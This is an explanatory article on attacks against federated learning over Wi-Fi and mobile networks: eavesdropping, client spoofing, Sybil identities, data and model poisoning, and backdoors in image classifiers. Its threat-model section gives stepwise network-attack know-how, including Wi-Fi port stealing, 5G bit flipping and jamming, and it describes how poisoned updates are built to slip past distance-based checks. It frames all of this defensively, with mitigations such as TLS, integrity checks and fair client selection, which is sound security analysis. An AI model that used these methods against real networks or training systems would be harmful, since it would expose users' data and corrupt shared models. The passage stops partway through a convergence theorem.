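# Sybil, spoofing and eavesdropping attacks on federated learning over wireless networks

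## Federated learning over radio links and how it is attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices. Each device, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server a model update, which is either the new weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the change in them. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They proposed it for phones, which hold typed text and photographs that are useful for training but often too private or too large to collect.

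Updates can expose private data even when the data itself stays on the client's device. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in a simple model based on word counts, an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Many clients send their updates by radio, over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, where anyone in range can pick up the signal and transmit their own. An attacker may use this access to read updates, pose as a client or invent clients, and then damage the shared model.

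### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each of them makes one or more training passes over its own examples, adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error, and returns the result. The server then takes a weighted average:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

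Here w_k denotes the weights client k returns, n_k the number of training examples it holds, and n the total number of examples across all clients in the round. This rule, called federated averaging (FedAvg), is the most widely used way of combining updates, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025).

Suppose three clients take part and the model has a single weight, which stands at 1.00 when the round begins.

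| Client | Examples held | Share of the average | Value returned | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.66 |

The contributions add up to 1.02, which is the new global value. A real model has thousands or millions of weights, and the server does the same sum for each.

The server cannot check the dataset sizes in the second column, because it never sees the data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on federated learning, therefore uses a version of the rule that gives every client an equal share, so that a malicious client gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its dataset. With equal shares, the result for the three clients above would be 1.03.

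### Why honest updates differ

Client A raised the weight and client B lowered it, but both may be honest. If each client's data were a random draw from the whole collection, every client's training would on average move the model in the same direction. Real clients' data rarely are, because people type and photograph different things, and some use their devices far more than others. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and clients can differ in the labels, features or quantity of their data.

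Uneven data across clients can slow training considerably. McMahan and colleagues divided a standard set of handwritten digits among 100 clients, with 600 images each. When they assigned the images at random, one of their networks reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. When they sorted the images first, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same network with the same training settings needed 229 rounds. However, uneven data does not always slow training. On a task of predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, the natural, uneven split took 41 rounds and a shuffled split took 192, perhaps because a few roles have many lines to train on.

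The spread of the updates matters more to a defender than the slower training. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) divided 50,000 small photographs among ten clients using a standard procedure for producing non-IID data. The clients received between about 1,100 and 9,700 images each, and on one client a single class out of ten made up 59% of the images. An honest update from such a client is likely to look unusual beside the others. A server that rejects unusual updates may therefore exclude the only client whose model recognizes a class well, but accepting them makes it easier for an attacker's updates to get through.

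### Separate uploads and sums in the air

How much the server can check depends on how the updates reach it. In a digital upload, each client sends packets in its own time slot or on its own frequencies. The server decodes each update separately, so it can compare A, B and C and leave one out.

In over-the-air aggregation, the clients instead transmit at the same moment on the same frequencies, so their signals add up on the way and the server receives only the sum. With equal shares, the server in the example would receive 3.10 and divide by three. It could not distinguish the honest values 1.20, 0.80 and 1.10 from values such as 1.00, −0.90 and 3.00, which have the same sum.

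Over-the-air aggregation is fast because the sum needs one slot however many clients join, whereas separate uploads need a slot for every client. But the signals have to arrive aligned closely enough for their sum to be meaningful, and the clients have to share a receiver or a coordinated group of receivers, as in one radio cell or on one factory floor. Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang (2025), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, warn that the method cannot simply be added to today's networks in software, since most deployed protocols are designed to keep devices' signals apart and decode each device's packets. They compare methods in a simulation with 30 devices. Hardware trials are smaller still. The prototype in *Timely Parameter Updating in Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) had two clients and one server, all on software-defined radios, and trained a model of about 109,000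 weights.

### Eavesdropping, spoofing and the Sybil attack

Eavesdropping means receiving transmissions meant for someone else. Spoofing means transmitting under the identity of a real device, and the most important case here is impersonating a client. In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under several identities. These may be fake clients with no real user or data behind them.

The three clients from the table, with digital uploads and shares by dataset size, show what each method is worth.

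If link encryption does not stop an eavesdropper from reading B's upload, the eavesdropper sees the value 0.80. Since the global value is 1.00, the eavesdropper can tell that B's data push this weight down. Over a whole model, such differences reveal information about B's data and show the attacker what an honest update looks like. Eavesdropping does not change the average, which is still 1.02.

A spoofer who takes B's place can send 3.00 instead of 0.80, which changes the average to 0.12 + 0.90 + 0.66 = 1.68. The spoofer gains B's 30% share of the average and also receives the current global model whenever the server selects that client. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can inspect the current round's model as having "white-box" knowledge, and one with no access to the model as working with a "black box".

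The attacker could instead leave A, B and C alone and enrol two fake clients, each claiming 500 examples and sending 3.00. The total would rise to 2,000 examples, half of them made up, so the fake clients would get half the weight and the average would rise to 2.01. Weighting all clients equally would remove the benefit of lying about dataset size and lower the average to 1.82, but the attacker could then gain weight by enrolling more fake clients.

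An attacker who already controls a compromised client, meaning a real enrolled device, may not need any of these methods. Attackers can also combine them. A stolen identity can be one of several used in a Sybil attack, and overheard updates can guide what the fake clients send.

Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* that the broadcast nature of radio makes all three attacks easier. Their argument is based on how radio works, not on a measured comparison with wired systems, and it is more convincing for some attacks than for others. Eavesdropping on a cable requires access to the cable, whereas anyone within range can receive a radio signal. But false accounts can be registered over any network, and radio may not make this much easier unless the server admits devices based on their radio identity.

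### Poisoning, backdoors and how to measure them

Once an attacker has a place in the training or a share of the average, it usually moves on to poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, so that training produces a bad update. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. Li and colleagues describe a crude version in which the attacker reverses the direction of the honest update.

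Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse at everything or to keep training from converging. Its effect is measured as the drop in main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right, relative to the same training run without an attack. An operator who tests the model regularly has a fair chance of noticing this drop.

A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs of the attacker's choosing, such as images that carry a small pattern called a trigger, while ordinary accuracy stays normal. Wan and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that opens for any man wearing glasses. They also write down the trade-off that the attacker's client makes in training, which is to minimise

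α · F + (1 − α) · F_A

where F is the error on the honest task, F_A the error on the attacker's task, and α a number between 0 and 1. With α at 1 the client is honest. As α falls, the client puts more effort into the backdoor, at some risk to the ordinary accuracy that keeps the attack hidden.

Evaluating a backdoor requires both main-task accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Suppose a model labels 9,200 of 10,000 clean images correctly, but labels 150 of 200 truck images carrying the trigger as "airplane", the class the attacker chose. The attack success rate is 75%, but someone who checks only the main-task accuracy of 92% would not notice the backdoor.

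The success rate needs a baseline measured before poisoning, because some attackers optimise the trigger against the current global model. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers reached success rates of up to 60% before any malicious client had begun to poison the model. Part of a high success rate may therefore come from a trigger that would fool a clean model too.

Backdoors also fade once the attacker has gone, because updates from honest clients gradually overwrite them. Persistence is usually measured by lifespan, which Dao and colleagues define as the number of rounds after the attack stops in which the success rate stays above 50%. In their tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients for 300 rounds, and training then continued for another 300 without an attack. Against plain averaging on a common image dataset, a fixed trigger pattern averaged 58% success over the last 30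 rounds of the attack and had a lifespan of 263 rounds. An optimised trigger reached 100% and had a lifespan of 299 rounds, though its real lifespan may be much longer because the test ended at 300. A third attack, which splits the trigger among several clients, reached 38% and had a lifespan of zero.

That zero is misleading because the attack, though it never reached the 50% threshold, still made the model give the attacker's intended output for more than a third of the triggered images. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that one configuration of its attack had a success rate of at least 50% in only 3 rounds after the attack ended, but at least 25% in 382. A lifespan therefore means little without its threshold, and a defender who cannot accept one wrong answer in four should set the threshold well below 50%.

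Removing malicious clients from training does not by itself remove the backdoor they planted in the model. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The new backdoor held steady for more than 1,000 further rounds, while two older kinds gradually weakened.

### Where federated learning runs over radio in 2026

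Federated learning is well established on phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) lists Google's uses on Android, which are next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and suggested replies. It also names Apple's Siri speech recognition and QuickType keyboard, and Meta's Papaya system, though the descriptions it cites for those two companies date from 2021 and 2022. In one training run for a Japanese keyboard model, 8.5 million phones contributed over 38 days and 3,000 rounds. A phone was available only while it was plugged in, sufficiently charged and connected to Wi-Fi, so the radio link is mostly an ordinary Wi-Fi network.

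In Google's new production system, phones no longer compute model updates. They upload their encrypted training data once, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas that hide the data even from the operator and release it only to programs published in advance. Google still calls this federated learning, a term it redefined in 2024 around privacy principles instead of where the computing happens. Phones in this system send no model updates over the air for an eavesdropper to intercept. Fake clients remain a concern because the guarantees cover how data is handled after upload, not whether it was genuine.

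Hospitals and banks use federated learning too, but between institutions, where nothing about the method calls for a radio link.

Vehicles and drones appear constantly in the research literature, but there is little evidence of actual use. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* describes the Swedish research institute's work with the company Zenseact on training across cars without moving images to a data centre, which led to a research paper. For drones, Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, a feature in the trade publication Army Technology, writes that militaries are "increasingly" considering battlefield learning. The drone federation that Sabo and colleagues attacked used small computers on the ground in place of aircraft.

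Reports of real attacks are even rarer. Wan and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2023, knew of no widely reported backdoor attack on wireless federated learning, and all the attack figures given above come from experiments.

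## Working out what an attacker on the radio link can see and send

There are few real attacks to learn from, so a defender has to reason from what the radio link allows. The usual tool is a threat model, a written list of who might attack, from what position, and what they could do from there. For federated learning over radio, the list should include at least an outsider within range, someone with access to the same network (such as a guest on the office Wi-Fi or an attacker who has hacked a printer), and an enrolled client.

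The defender then works out what each attacker can read, forge and block. Treating uploads and downloads separately helps, because some attacks affect only one of them. An intercepted upload exposes one client's data, and an intercepted download exposes the current global model.

Two layers of encryption affect what an attacker on the radio link can see and send. Link encryption covers only the hop between a device and its Wi-Fi access point or mobile base station. End-to-end encryption covers the whole path from the client's software to the server. Its most common form is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind HTTPS. TLS encrypts each message, lets the receiver detect any alteration, and has the client check the server's certificate. Whoever runs the training can usually require TLS but often can't control link encryption, because clients connect through home routers and mobile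 operators.

### Receiving a signal is not reading an update

Anyone with a suitable antenna can record client B's transmission. To recover the value 0.80 from the recording, an attacker must lock on to the signal, pick out B's packets, decode them without errors and remove every layer of encryption. The attacker must also know how the model's weights are laid out in the message.

An eavesdropper's decoding is also imperfect. Luo, Garbelini and colleagues (2025), in *SNI5GECT*, built a 5G eavesdropping system around a software-defined radio. It decoded more than 80% of unencrypted messages in both directions at up to 20 metres from the phone. An update is far longer than the set-up messages they targeted. A model of 109,000 weights, at four bytes each, fills about 300 ordinary internet packets. The server can have a lost packet resent, but an eavesdropper cannot, so its copy may have gaps.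 An incomplete copy can still reveal a good deal about the client's data, so a defender should not rely on poor reception.

### Wi-Fi

An open Wi-Fi network has no link encryption, so without TLS an outsider can read both updates and global models, and can send packets under another device's address.

WPA2 and WPA3 are the two current generations of Wi-Fi encryption. A device that joins the network agrees on a session key with the access point, and the two encrypt their traffic with it. This prevents anyone without the password from reading the traffic, provided the equipment has the fixes for known flaws. But passwords leak. Wan and colleagues cite Canon's August 2023 warning that some of its inkjet printers kept their Wi-Fi settings, including the password, after a reset. Anyone who picked up a discarded printer could have joined its former owner's network.

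In the Personal variants of WPA2 and WPA3, everyone uses the same password. Under WPA2-Personal, an attacker who knows the password and records a device joining the network can calculate that device's session key, then read its traffic and inject packets. If the device is already connected, the attacker can force it off and record it rejoining. WPA3-Personal prevents this calculation, but the attacker can still set up a copy of the access point with the same password and relay the traffic of any device that connects to it. Neither method generally works against the Enterprise variants, which give each user separate credentials.

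Many access points also offer client isolation, a setting meant to stop devices on the same network from attacking each other, but no standard defines it. In *AirSnitch*, Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five home routers, two open-source router systems, four business-grade devices and two university networks, and found that it failed in at least one way on each.

Their most relevant attack for federated learning is port stealing, which works even on Enterprise networks:

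1. The attacker notes the victim's hardware address, which is visible over the air.
2. It joins the same access point under that address, but through a different network name or frequency band, for example the guest network.
3. It sends a burst of packets, and the access point updates its record of where that address can be reached.
4. The access point now sends the victim's incoming traffic to the attacker, encrypted with the attacker's session key.

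The attacker does not need to break the Wi-Fi encryption, because the access point applies the wrong key. If the guest network is open, the access point transmits the victim's traffic without link encryption, and anyone nearby can read it. At both universities, Zhou and colleagues joined the open guest network and intercepted traffic bound for their own test device on the protected network.

That traffic was all incoming, so a federated client in the same position would have exposed the global model but not its own update. To intercept uploads, the attacker has to pose as the gateway, the router that leads to the internet. This worked in at least one configuration on nine of the 11 devices, compared with eight for downloads. The researchers did not try it at the universities, where it could have affected other users. On one Netgear router, the full attack in both directions took about two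 seconds, and the victim's video stream continued without significant lag.

Network configuration affects whether these attacks work. Two open-source router systems blocked port stealing between guest and main networks when each network had its own internal switch. On a TP-Link access point, putting guests in a separate virtual network stopped the attacks.

If the update is sent over TLS, an attacker who intercepts it gets only ciphertext. Zhou and colleagues note that the attacker can still see the internet addresses at both ends and the pattern of traffic, but could read the contents only by exploiting a flaw in unpatched TLS software. They add that services on a local network are more likely to run without encryption. A training server on a factory's own Wi-Fi is a local service, so its operator should check that TLS is on.

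### 4G and 5G

In a mobile network, each phone's keys come from a secret on its SIM card, so being a subscriber gives an attacker little advantage over an outsider. The weaknesses are in the messages exchanged before encryption starts and in protections that operators may not turn on.

A phone and a base station exchange unencrypted messages until they have authenticated each other. Phones go through this phase whenever they reconnect, for instance after a lift ride, a long tunnel or a flight. Luo and colleagues injected their own messages into this phase at up to 20 metres and succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. They could crash a phone's modem or force the phone onto an older generation of network. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, acknowledged the risk from a new downgrade attack that the researchers found.

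An attacker can also run a fake base station with a stronger signal than the real one. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) notes that, without the network's keys, this attacker is also limited to the phase before authentication. A client uploads its update only after that phase, so neither attack should expose the update, even without TLS. Both attacks can still keep the client out of a round. *Integrity Under Siege* (2025) describes a rejection message from a fake station that instructs a phone to stop trying to connect to 4G or 5G at all.

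A client pushed down to 4G also loses some protection, because 4G does not check the integrity of user data. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) reports that researchers have altered 4G user data with software-defined radios. 5G equipment must support both encryption and an integrity check for user data, but the operator decides whether to use them and can select a "null" scheme that sends everything in plaintext. According to *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (2025), only the integrity check on control messages is compulsory.

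If data is encrypted but has no integrity check, an attacker can change it without being able to read it. 5G encrypts by combining each bit of the message with a bit of a secret keystream, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. In *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network*, Kim, Duan and Ray (2025) used this to change a vehicle's reported acceleration from 2.0 to 4.0. The attacker has to know where the number is in the packet but does not need to know its value.

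Model weights are often stored in the same number format. Flipping one particular bit in client B's value of 0.80 gives 1.60, which would move the global average in the three-client example from 1.02 to 1.26. Flipping the highest exponent bit would turn 0.80 into a 39-digit number and make the average useless.

The attacker also has to get past the packet's checksum, a simple sum for catching transmission errors, by flipping a matching bit there. In tests with 500 messages from each of three vehicles, this worked for 48% to 51% of two-bit changes but only 3% to 6% of eight-bit changes. Kim and colleagues made the changes in the sender's software, assuming that an attacker could intercept the signal and pass on an altered version. Their tests show that altered messages can be accepted, but didn't measure how hard it would be to alter them over the air. Switching on 5G's integrity check would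 catch almost all such changes and add four bytes to each packet.

TLS has its own integrity check, so the server should reject an altered update, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. If it does, the attacker could interrupt the upload but not change the weight.

A mobile operator's radio encryption also ends at the base station. User data then crosses the operator's network unprotected unless the operator encrypts that part of the route too, which it may not do if it considers the base station's site secure. *Poster* (2025), a short paper on testing industrial 5G devices, adds that the connection from the operator's core to outside networks has no standard protection, and concludes that user data needs something like TLS. The dangerous insider in a mobile network is therefore someone with access to the operator's equipment, who could read an update sent without TLS.

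### What remains visible under TLS

TLS does not hide the fact that two machines are communicating. On encrypted Wi-Fi, an outsider still sees the devices' hardware addresses and the length and timing of each transmission. On mobile networks, *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (2026) lists scheduling grants among the signals an eavesdropper can decode. A scheduling grant is an unencrypted message from the base station that sets when a phone can send data and how much.

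Federated learning probably produces an easily recognised traffic pattern of a download, a pause for training, and an upload about the same size as the download. This pattern can show which devices are taking part in a round, and a long pause may indicate a large dataset or a slow device. The length of an uncompressed update reveals nothing about the client's data because it is the same whatever the data are.

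An attacker can use this to choose whom to block. Jamming, which means drowning out a signal with a stronger one, needs no keys and works no matter how the signal is encrypted. If client B's upload never arrives, the server averages A and C alone, and the result rises from 1.02 to 1.11. The server would see that B is missing, but phones drop out of training for many reasons unrelated to an attack. An attacker who repeatedly blocked the clients that hold a certain kind of data could skew the model without sending any updates.

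### The enrolled client

Encryption does little to stop an attack by an enrolled client, because the client is one end of the encrypted connection. The server sends it the global model and accepts its updates, so the client can poison the model through those updates. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues treat poisoning, backdoors and Sybil attacks as threats to federated learning over any kind of network.

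TLS stops an enrolled client from reading other clients' updates. Without TLS, the client can eavesdrop as easily as anyone else in the same position on the network, and it can readily use what it intercepts.

### Does radio make poisoning worse?

Wan and colleagues compare five types of backdoor attack and rate four as worse over wireless networks: label flipping, triggers split among several clients, replacement of a client's local model, and attacks on the aggregation, in which the attacker scales up its update until it dominates the average. The exception is a trigger planted by a single client. They again cite the broadcast nature of radio as the reason, but it does not explain all five ratings equally well.

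Label flipping has the weakest connection to the radio link. The attacker only has to change labels in its own training data, and the survey describes the attack as "agnostic" to the communication interface. The survey adds that label flipping can slow training and so congest the radio channel for longer, but this harms the network without making the backdoor stronger.

Split triggers need several clients, so an attacker who can spoof or invent identities does benefit. But the survey also suggests that overheard updates could help an attacker design a trigger to suit the model, and a single client could use them just as well, so it is unclear why single-client triggers should be the exception.

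The argument is strongest for model replacement and attacks on the aggregation. Both require detailed knowledge of the training, and an attacker who can read honest clients' updates can make its own resemble them. TLS largely removes this advantage by encrypting the updates, though the attacker might still count the participants from the traffic pattern. It would not need to eavesdrop to see how close the model is to its final state, because its own client receives the model.

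Wan and colleagues measured none of this in the survey's own experiments, which had no radio channel. They trained a model on small pictures of clothing with 100 clients, ten picked at random in each round. They did not compare wired with wireless networks or test single-client triggers.

| Attack | Clients compromised | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
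| Label flipping | 10% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| Split trigger | 20% | 57.1% | 75.6% |
| Local model replacement | 50% | 72.0% | 88.9% |
| Attack on the aggregation | 50% | 79.9% | 91.7% |

The attacker had five times as many clients for model replacement as for label flipping, so these results don't confirm, as the survey says they do, that model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning. The difference could come from the number of clients rather than the method.

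The radio link may also hinder an attacker. Wan and colleagues suggest that noise and transmission errors could weaken a malicious update, and that a distant attacker with a poor signal would spend much of the round uploading and have less time to train its backdoor. They again offer an argument without measurements.

### Link quality and who gets selected

Radio conditions also affect which clients the server chooses. Wan and colleagues point out that wireless systems often favour clients with fast processors and good connections, because a slow client holds up the round. An attacker near the server's antenna, or with a clear line of sight to it, may therefore take part more often than an honest client behind a wall.

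If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, each client takes part in about one round in ten. If it always picks the ten with the best links, an attacker among them can try to poison the model in every round and renew a backdoor as it fades.

Honest clients with weak links may also send worse updates, because in a round of fixed length, a client that takes longer to upload has less time to train. Where clients take turns on the channel, those that upload first have the least training time. Wan and colleagues expect these undertrained updates to make the global model more vulnerable to backdoors.

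They recommend fair selection and scheduling, so that no group of clients dominates the training. This is likely to slow the rounds, because the server has to wait for clients with poor connections. An operator can check whether a group is dominating by counting how often each client has taken part and comparing the counts with signal strength. Random selection does not fully prevent this if the server draws only from devices that are charging and on Wi-Fi, since an attacker can keep its devices in that state all day.

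### The record of incidents

Wan and colleagues cite no reported attack on wireless federated learning. They cite only the Canon printers and the poisoning of Google's spam filter with malicious emails, neither of which involved federated learning. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because an operator who does not search for triggers is unlikely to find a backdoor.

The evidence for weaknesses in the links is better. Zhou and colleagues ran their university tests on working networks, with permission, and used their own device as the victim. A defender can reasonably treat interception on shared Wi-Fi as an attack that works today, and poisoning a model with the intercepted data as one shown only in experiments.

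### Capabilities by attacker and link

The table assumes that the mobile operator has switched encryption on, that clients check the server's certificate, and that their TLS software is up to date. "Traffic pattern" means the timing and size of transmissions. Every attacker in the table who is within radio range can also block a client by jamming.

| Attacker | Link protection | Remaining capability without TLS | Remaining capability with TLS |
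|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider in range | Open Wi-Fi | Read and forge updates and models | See hardware and internet addresses and traffic pattern |
| Outsider in range | WPA2 or WPA3 | See hardware addresses and traffic pattern | The same |
| Outsider in range | 4G, or 5G without integrity check | See traffic pattern; alter data unread if able to relay the signal | See traffic pattern; interrupt uploads |
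| Outsider in range | 5G with integrity check | See traffic pattern; push the device down to 4G | The same |
| Admitted to the Wi-Fi network | WPA2-Personal | Read and forge updates and models | See addresses and traffic pattern; interrupt uploads |
| Admitted to the Wi-Fi network | WPA3-Personal | Read and forge through a copied access point or failed client isolation | See addresses and traffic pattern; interrupt uploads |
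| Admitted to the Wi-Fi network | WPA2- or WPA3-Enterprise | Read and forge where client isolation fails | See addresses and traffic pattern; interrupt uploads |
| Insider at the mobile operator | 4G or 5G | Read and forge beyond the base station where the operator adds no encryption | See addresses and traffic pattern; interrupt uploads |
| Enrolled client | Any | Receive the global model and send poisoned updates; eavesdrop as its position allows | Receive the global model and send poisoned updates |

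## Poisoned updates built from overheard ones

An attacker enrolled as a client can send the server any update, but without training data it has little to base one on. Random numbers would damage the model, but they would look unlike the honest clients' updates. If clients upload without TLS, the attacker can overhear their updates on the radio and build its own from them.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, designed an attack of this kind. In each round, the attacker receives the global model like any other client, overhears the models that honest clients upload, and computes a malicious model from them. It also claims a dataset it does not have, so that its model counts in the average. The attacker has to upload late because it needs the other clients' models from the same round. Setting a short deadline or making it upload early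 would make the attack harder.

### Raising the loss while staying close

The attacker looks for the malicious model w_a that solves this problem:

maximise F(w_g) subject to d(w_a, w_g) ≤ d_T

Here w_g is the global model after the server has averaged w_a into it, and F(w_g) is the global loss, the model's error on all the clients' data. The distance d is the Euclidean distance between two models' weights. The attacker keeps d below a limit, d_T, because a server may discard updates that lie far from the others, as the selection rule Krum does.

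To pursue both aims at once, the attacker maximises a single score:

F(w_g) − λ · d(w_a, w_g)

The number λ sets the penalty for distance, and the attacker adjusts it after every round. The penalty should grow when the malicious model is too far away, but the published formula shrinks it. This may be a misprint, so anyone who re-creates the attack to test a defence should check the sign.

Li and colleagues do not explain how the attacker would estimate F, which depends on client data the attacker has never seen.

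### How the attacker recombines the models

The attack treats the overheard models as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. It then works in four steps:

1. The attacker makes each client's model a point and links every pair by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
2. It feeds the graph to a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph into a short description and rebuilds it from that. Training steers the rebuilt graph towards one that raises the attacker's score.
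3. Using the original graph, the attacker splits the overheard models into components: what they all share, and the various ways in which they differ.
4. It puts these genuine components back together according to the rebuilt graph and uploads one of the resulting models.

The last two steps amount to mixing the overheard models in new proportions. If the attacker builds both graphs in the standard way, the proportions add up to 1, though some can be negative.

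Such a mixture is hard to spot, as the earlier example of three clients with equal shares shows. Clients A, B and C have values of 1.20, 0.80 and 1.10, with an average of 1.03. Suppose the attacker adds two thirds of A's value to two thirds of C's and subtracts one third of B's, which gives 1.27. B's value is 0.23 below the average and the malicious value is 0.23 above it, so a check on distance from the honest average would treat them alike. Once the server includes the malicious value, the average moves to 1.09, which is 0.18 from the malicious value and 0.29 from B's honest one.

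Each such shift is small, but the attacker repeats it in every round, and the honest clients start their next round of training from the damaged model.

### The variational version

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning*, made each point in the graph an individual model weight, with strong links between weights that vary together from client to client. With five overheard clients, the 2023 graph has about five points, whereas the new one has as many as the attacker chooses to include (100, 200 or 300 in the experiments). The computation needed for an exact decomposition grows with the cube of the number of points, so the attacker uses an approximation that keeps only the strongest patterns.

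The autoencoder is also variational, so it describes each point by a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The attacker also no longer uses every model it overhears. It selects a group whose total distance from the average stays below a limit, since the server may be discarding outliers too. The published selection rule seems incomplete, because it minimises the total distance without requiring a minimum number of clients, so selecting no clients would give the lowest total.

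According to Li and colleagues, the 2024 attack still works if the attacker overhears only one honest model, but less well.

### Results on small image classifiers

Both studies trained support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate classes with the widest possible margin. Both used the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and each ran its simulations on a single workstation.

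| | Graph autoencoder (2023) | Variational version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest devices in the main tests | 5 to 25 | 5 to 30 |
| Overheard devices | 3, rising to 25 | 1, rising to 25 |
| Fall in accuracy, MNIST | 13.6% | 27.4% |
| Fall in accuracy, FashionMNIST | 11.2% | 32.3% |
| Fall in accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 24.9% |

These drops compare an attacker who overhears a few devices with one who overhears 25, so they measure the effect of overhearing more devices, not the total damage. They also don't show that the variational attack is stronger, because the second study started from one overheard device instead of three.

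The damage in other tests was uneven. When the 2023 attack was tested on MNIST with five devices, accuracy fell from 75% to 55% on one device and from 92% to 59% on another. On FashionMNIST, two devices lost 37% and 24%, while two others improved slightly but learned much more slowly. The global model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on FashionMNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues say training reaches 96% without an attack.

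The models were far simpler than those on today's phones, and they may have had to separate only two classes, which would make the task easier than one would expect from the datasets. Both papers use the two-class form of the loss function, and the 2023 paper's illustration for MNIST involves only zeros and sixes. If so, random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

### The share of attackers

The 2023 study used one attacker by default, but some runs had two attackers for every five honest devices, making attackers 29% of all clients. At that ratio, with 15 honest devices, average accuracy fell by about 20% on MNIST, 37% on FashionMNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10. When the number of attackers stayed at two, accuracy recovered as more honest devices joined.

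An attacker could plausibly reach a 29% share in a factory with seven machines by compromising two of them. The same share of the 8.5 million phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model is about 2.4 million, so an attacker there would need an easy way to create fake clients or get its own devices selected more often.

One test in the 2024 study used three honest devices and up to five attackers, yet accuracy fell by only about 5% on MNIST, 12% on FashionMNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small and explain that a large drop could give the attacker away. But the distance limit that hides the attack may also make it weak.

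A comparison with two simpler attacks supports this. One sent models from a fake device, and the other added random noise to the global model. With five attackers and five honest devices, the variational attack left accuracy 5% to 6% lower than the fake-device attack did. The random noise did more damage than either, but its updates lay much farther from the global model, so eavesdropping mainly helped the attacker conceal its updates in these tests.

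### How well the updates hide

The evidence that these attacks can be concealed is mostly one measurement, distance from the global model. In both studies, the malicious models lay closer to the global model than the honest ones did, so a server that rejects distant updates would keep them. The graph helps keep the malicious models close. When Li and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary variational autoencoder, those models moved well outside the honest range.

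However, an update that is always closer to the average than everyone else's is also unusual. A server that checks for updates that are too close, as well as too far, might catch the attacker. Honest clients with typical data may also be close to the average, so this check would need testing on non-IID data before use.

The measured distance also understates how far an attacker's update is from the honest ones, because the average includes that update. If attackers make up a fraction s of equally weighted clients and all send the same model, their distance from the global model is (1 − s) times their distance from the honest average. In the 2024 distance test, which had three attackers and five honest devices, the distance would have shrunk by 37.5% if the attackers had sent identical models. A server could reduce this effect by comparing each update with the average of the others.

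In many of these experiments, the global model's accuracy swung from round to round. Regular testing would reveal these swings even if the poisoned updates were concealed, but finding the client responsible is harder.

### The assumption that updates are readable

Neither study includes a radio link, so neither measures how many updates an attacker would recover. The strongest results require the attacker to overhear 25 devices, all within range of its receiver. That range was at most 20 metres in the 5G tests described earlier.

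The attacker also has to get past any encryption. In 2023, Li and colleagues addressed this in one sentence, saying that cryptography helps "to some extent" but that attackers have deciphered encrypted information before. In 2024, Li and colleagues cited two papers on TLS. One is about dangers in session tickets, which let a client resume an earlier connection, and the other is about certificate problems on small connected devices. Neither paper shows that an attacker can routinely read correctly configured TLS traffic.

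The 2024 paper also mentions quantum computers, but the attacker must decrypt the other clients' uploads before the round closes. Recording traffic and breaking the encryption years later could expose clients' data, but it would be too late to poison the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks*, a survey with the same lead author, recommend cryptographic protection of updates against attackers who try to infer private data from them. The same protection would also block the graph-based attacks, which need to read overheard updates to build poisoned ones.

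### Problems in the convergence proof

The 2023 paper also contains a theorem about how training behaves under attack. It limits the gap between the attacked model's loss and the lowest possible loss after t rounds:

gap ≤ Θ · ζ^t + (1 − ζ^t) / (1 − ζ) · ρηDD_a / (D − D_a)² · F_max

with

ζ = 1 − ρηD² / (D − D_a)²

Here Θ is the gap at the start, D is the total number of examples that clients report, D_a is the number the attacker claims, and η is the training step size. The constant ρ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and F_max is the highest loss the attacker's model can have.

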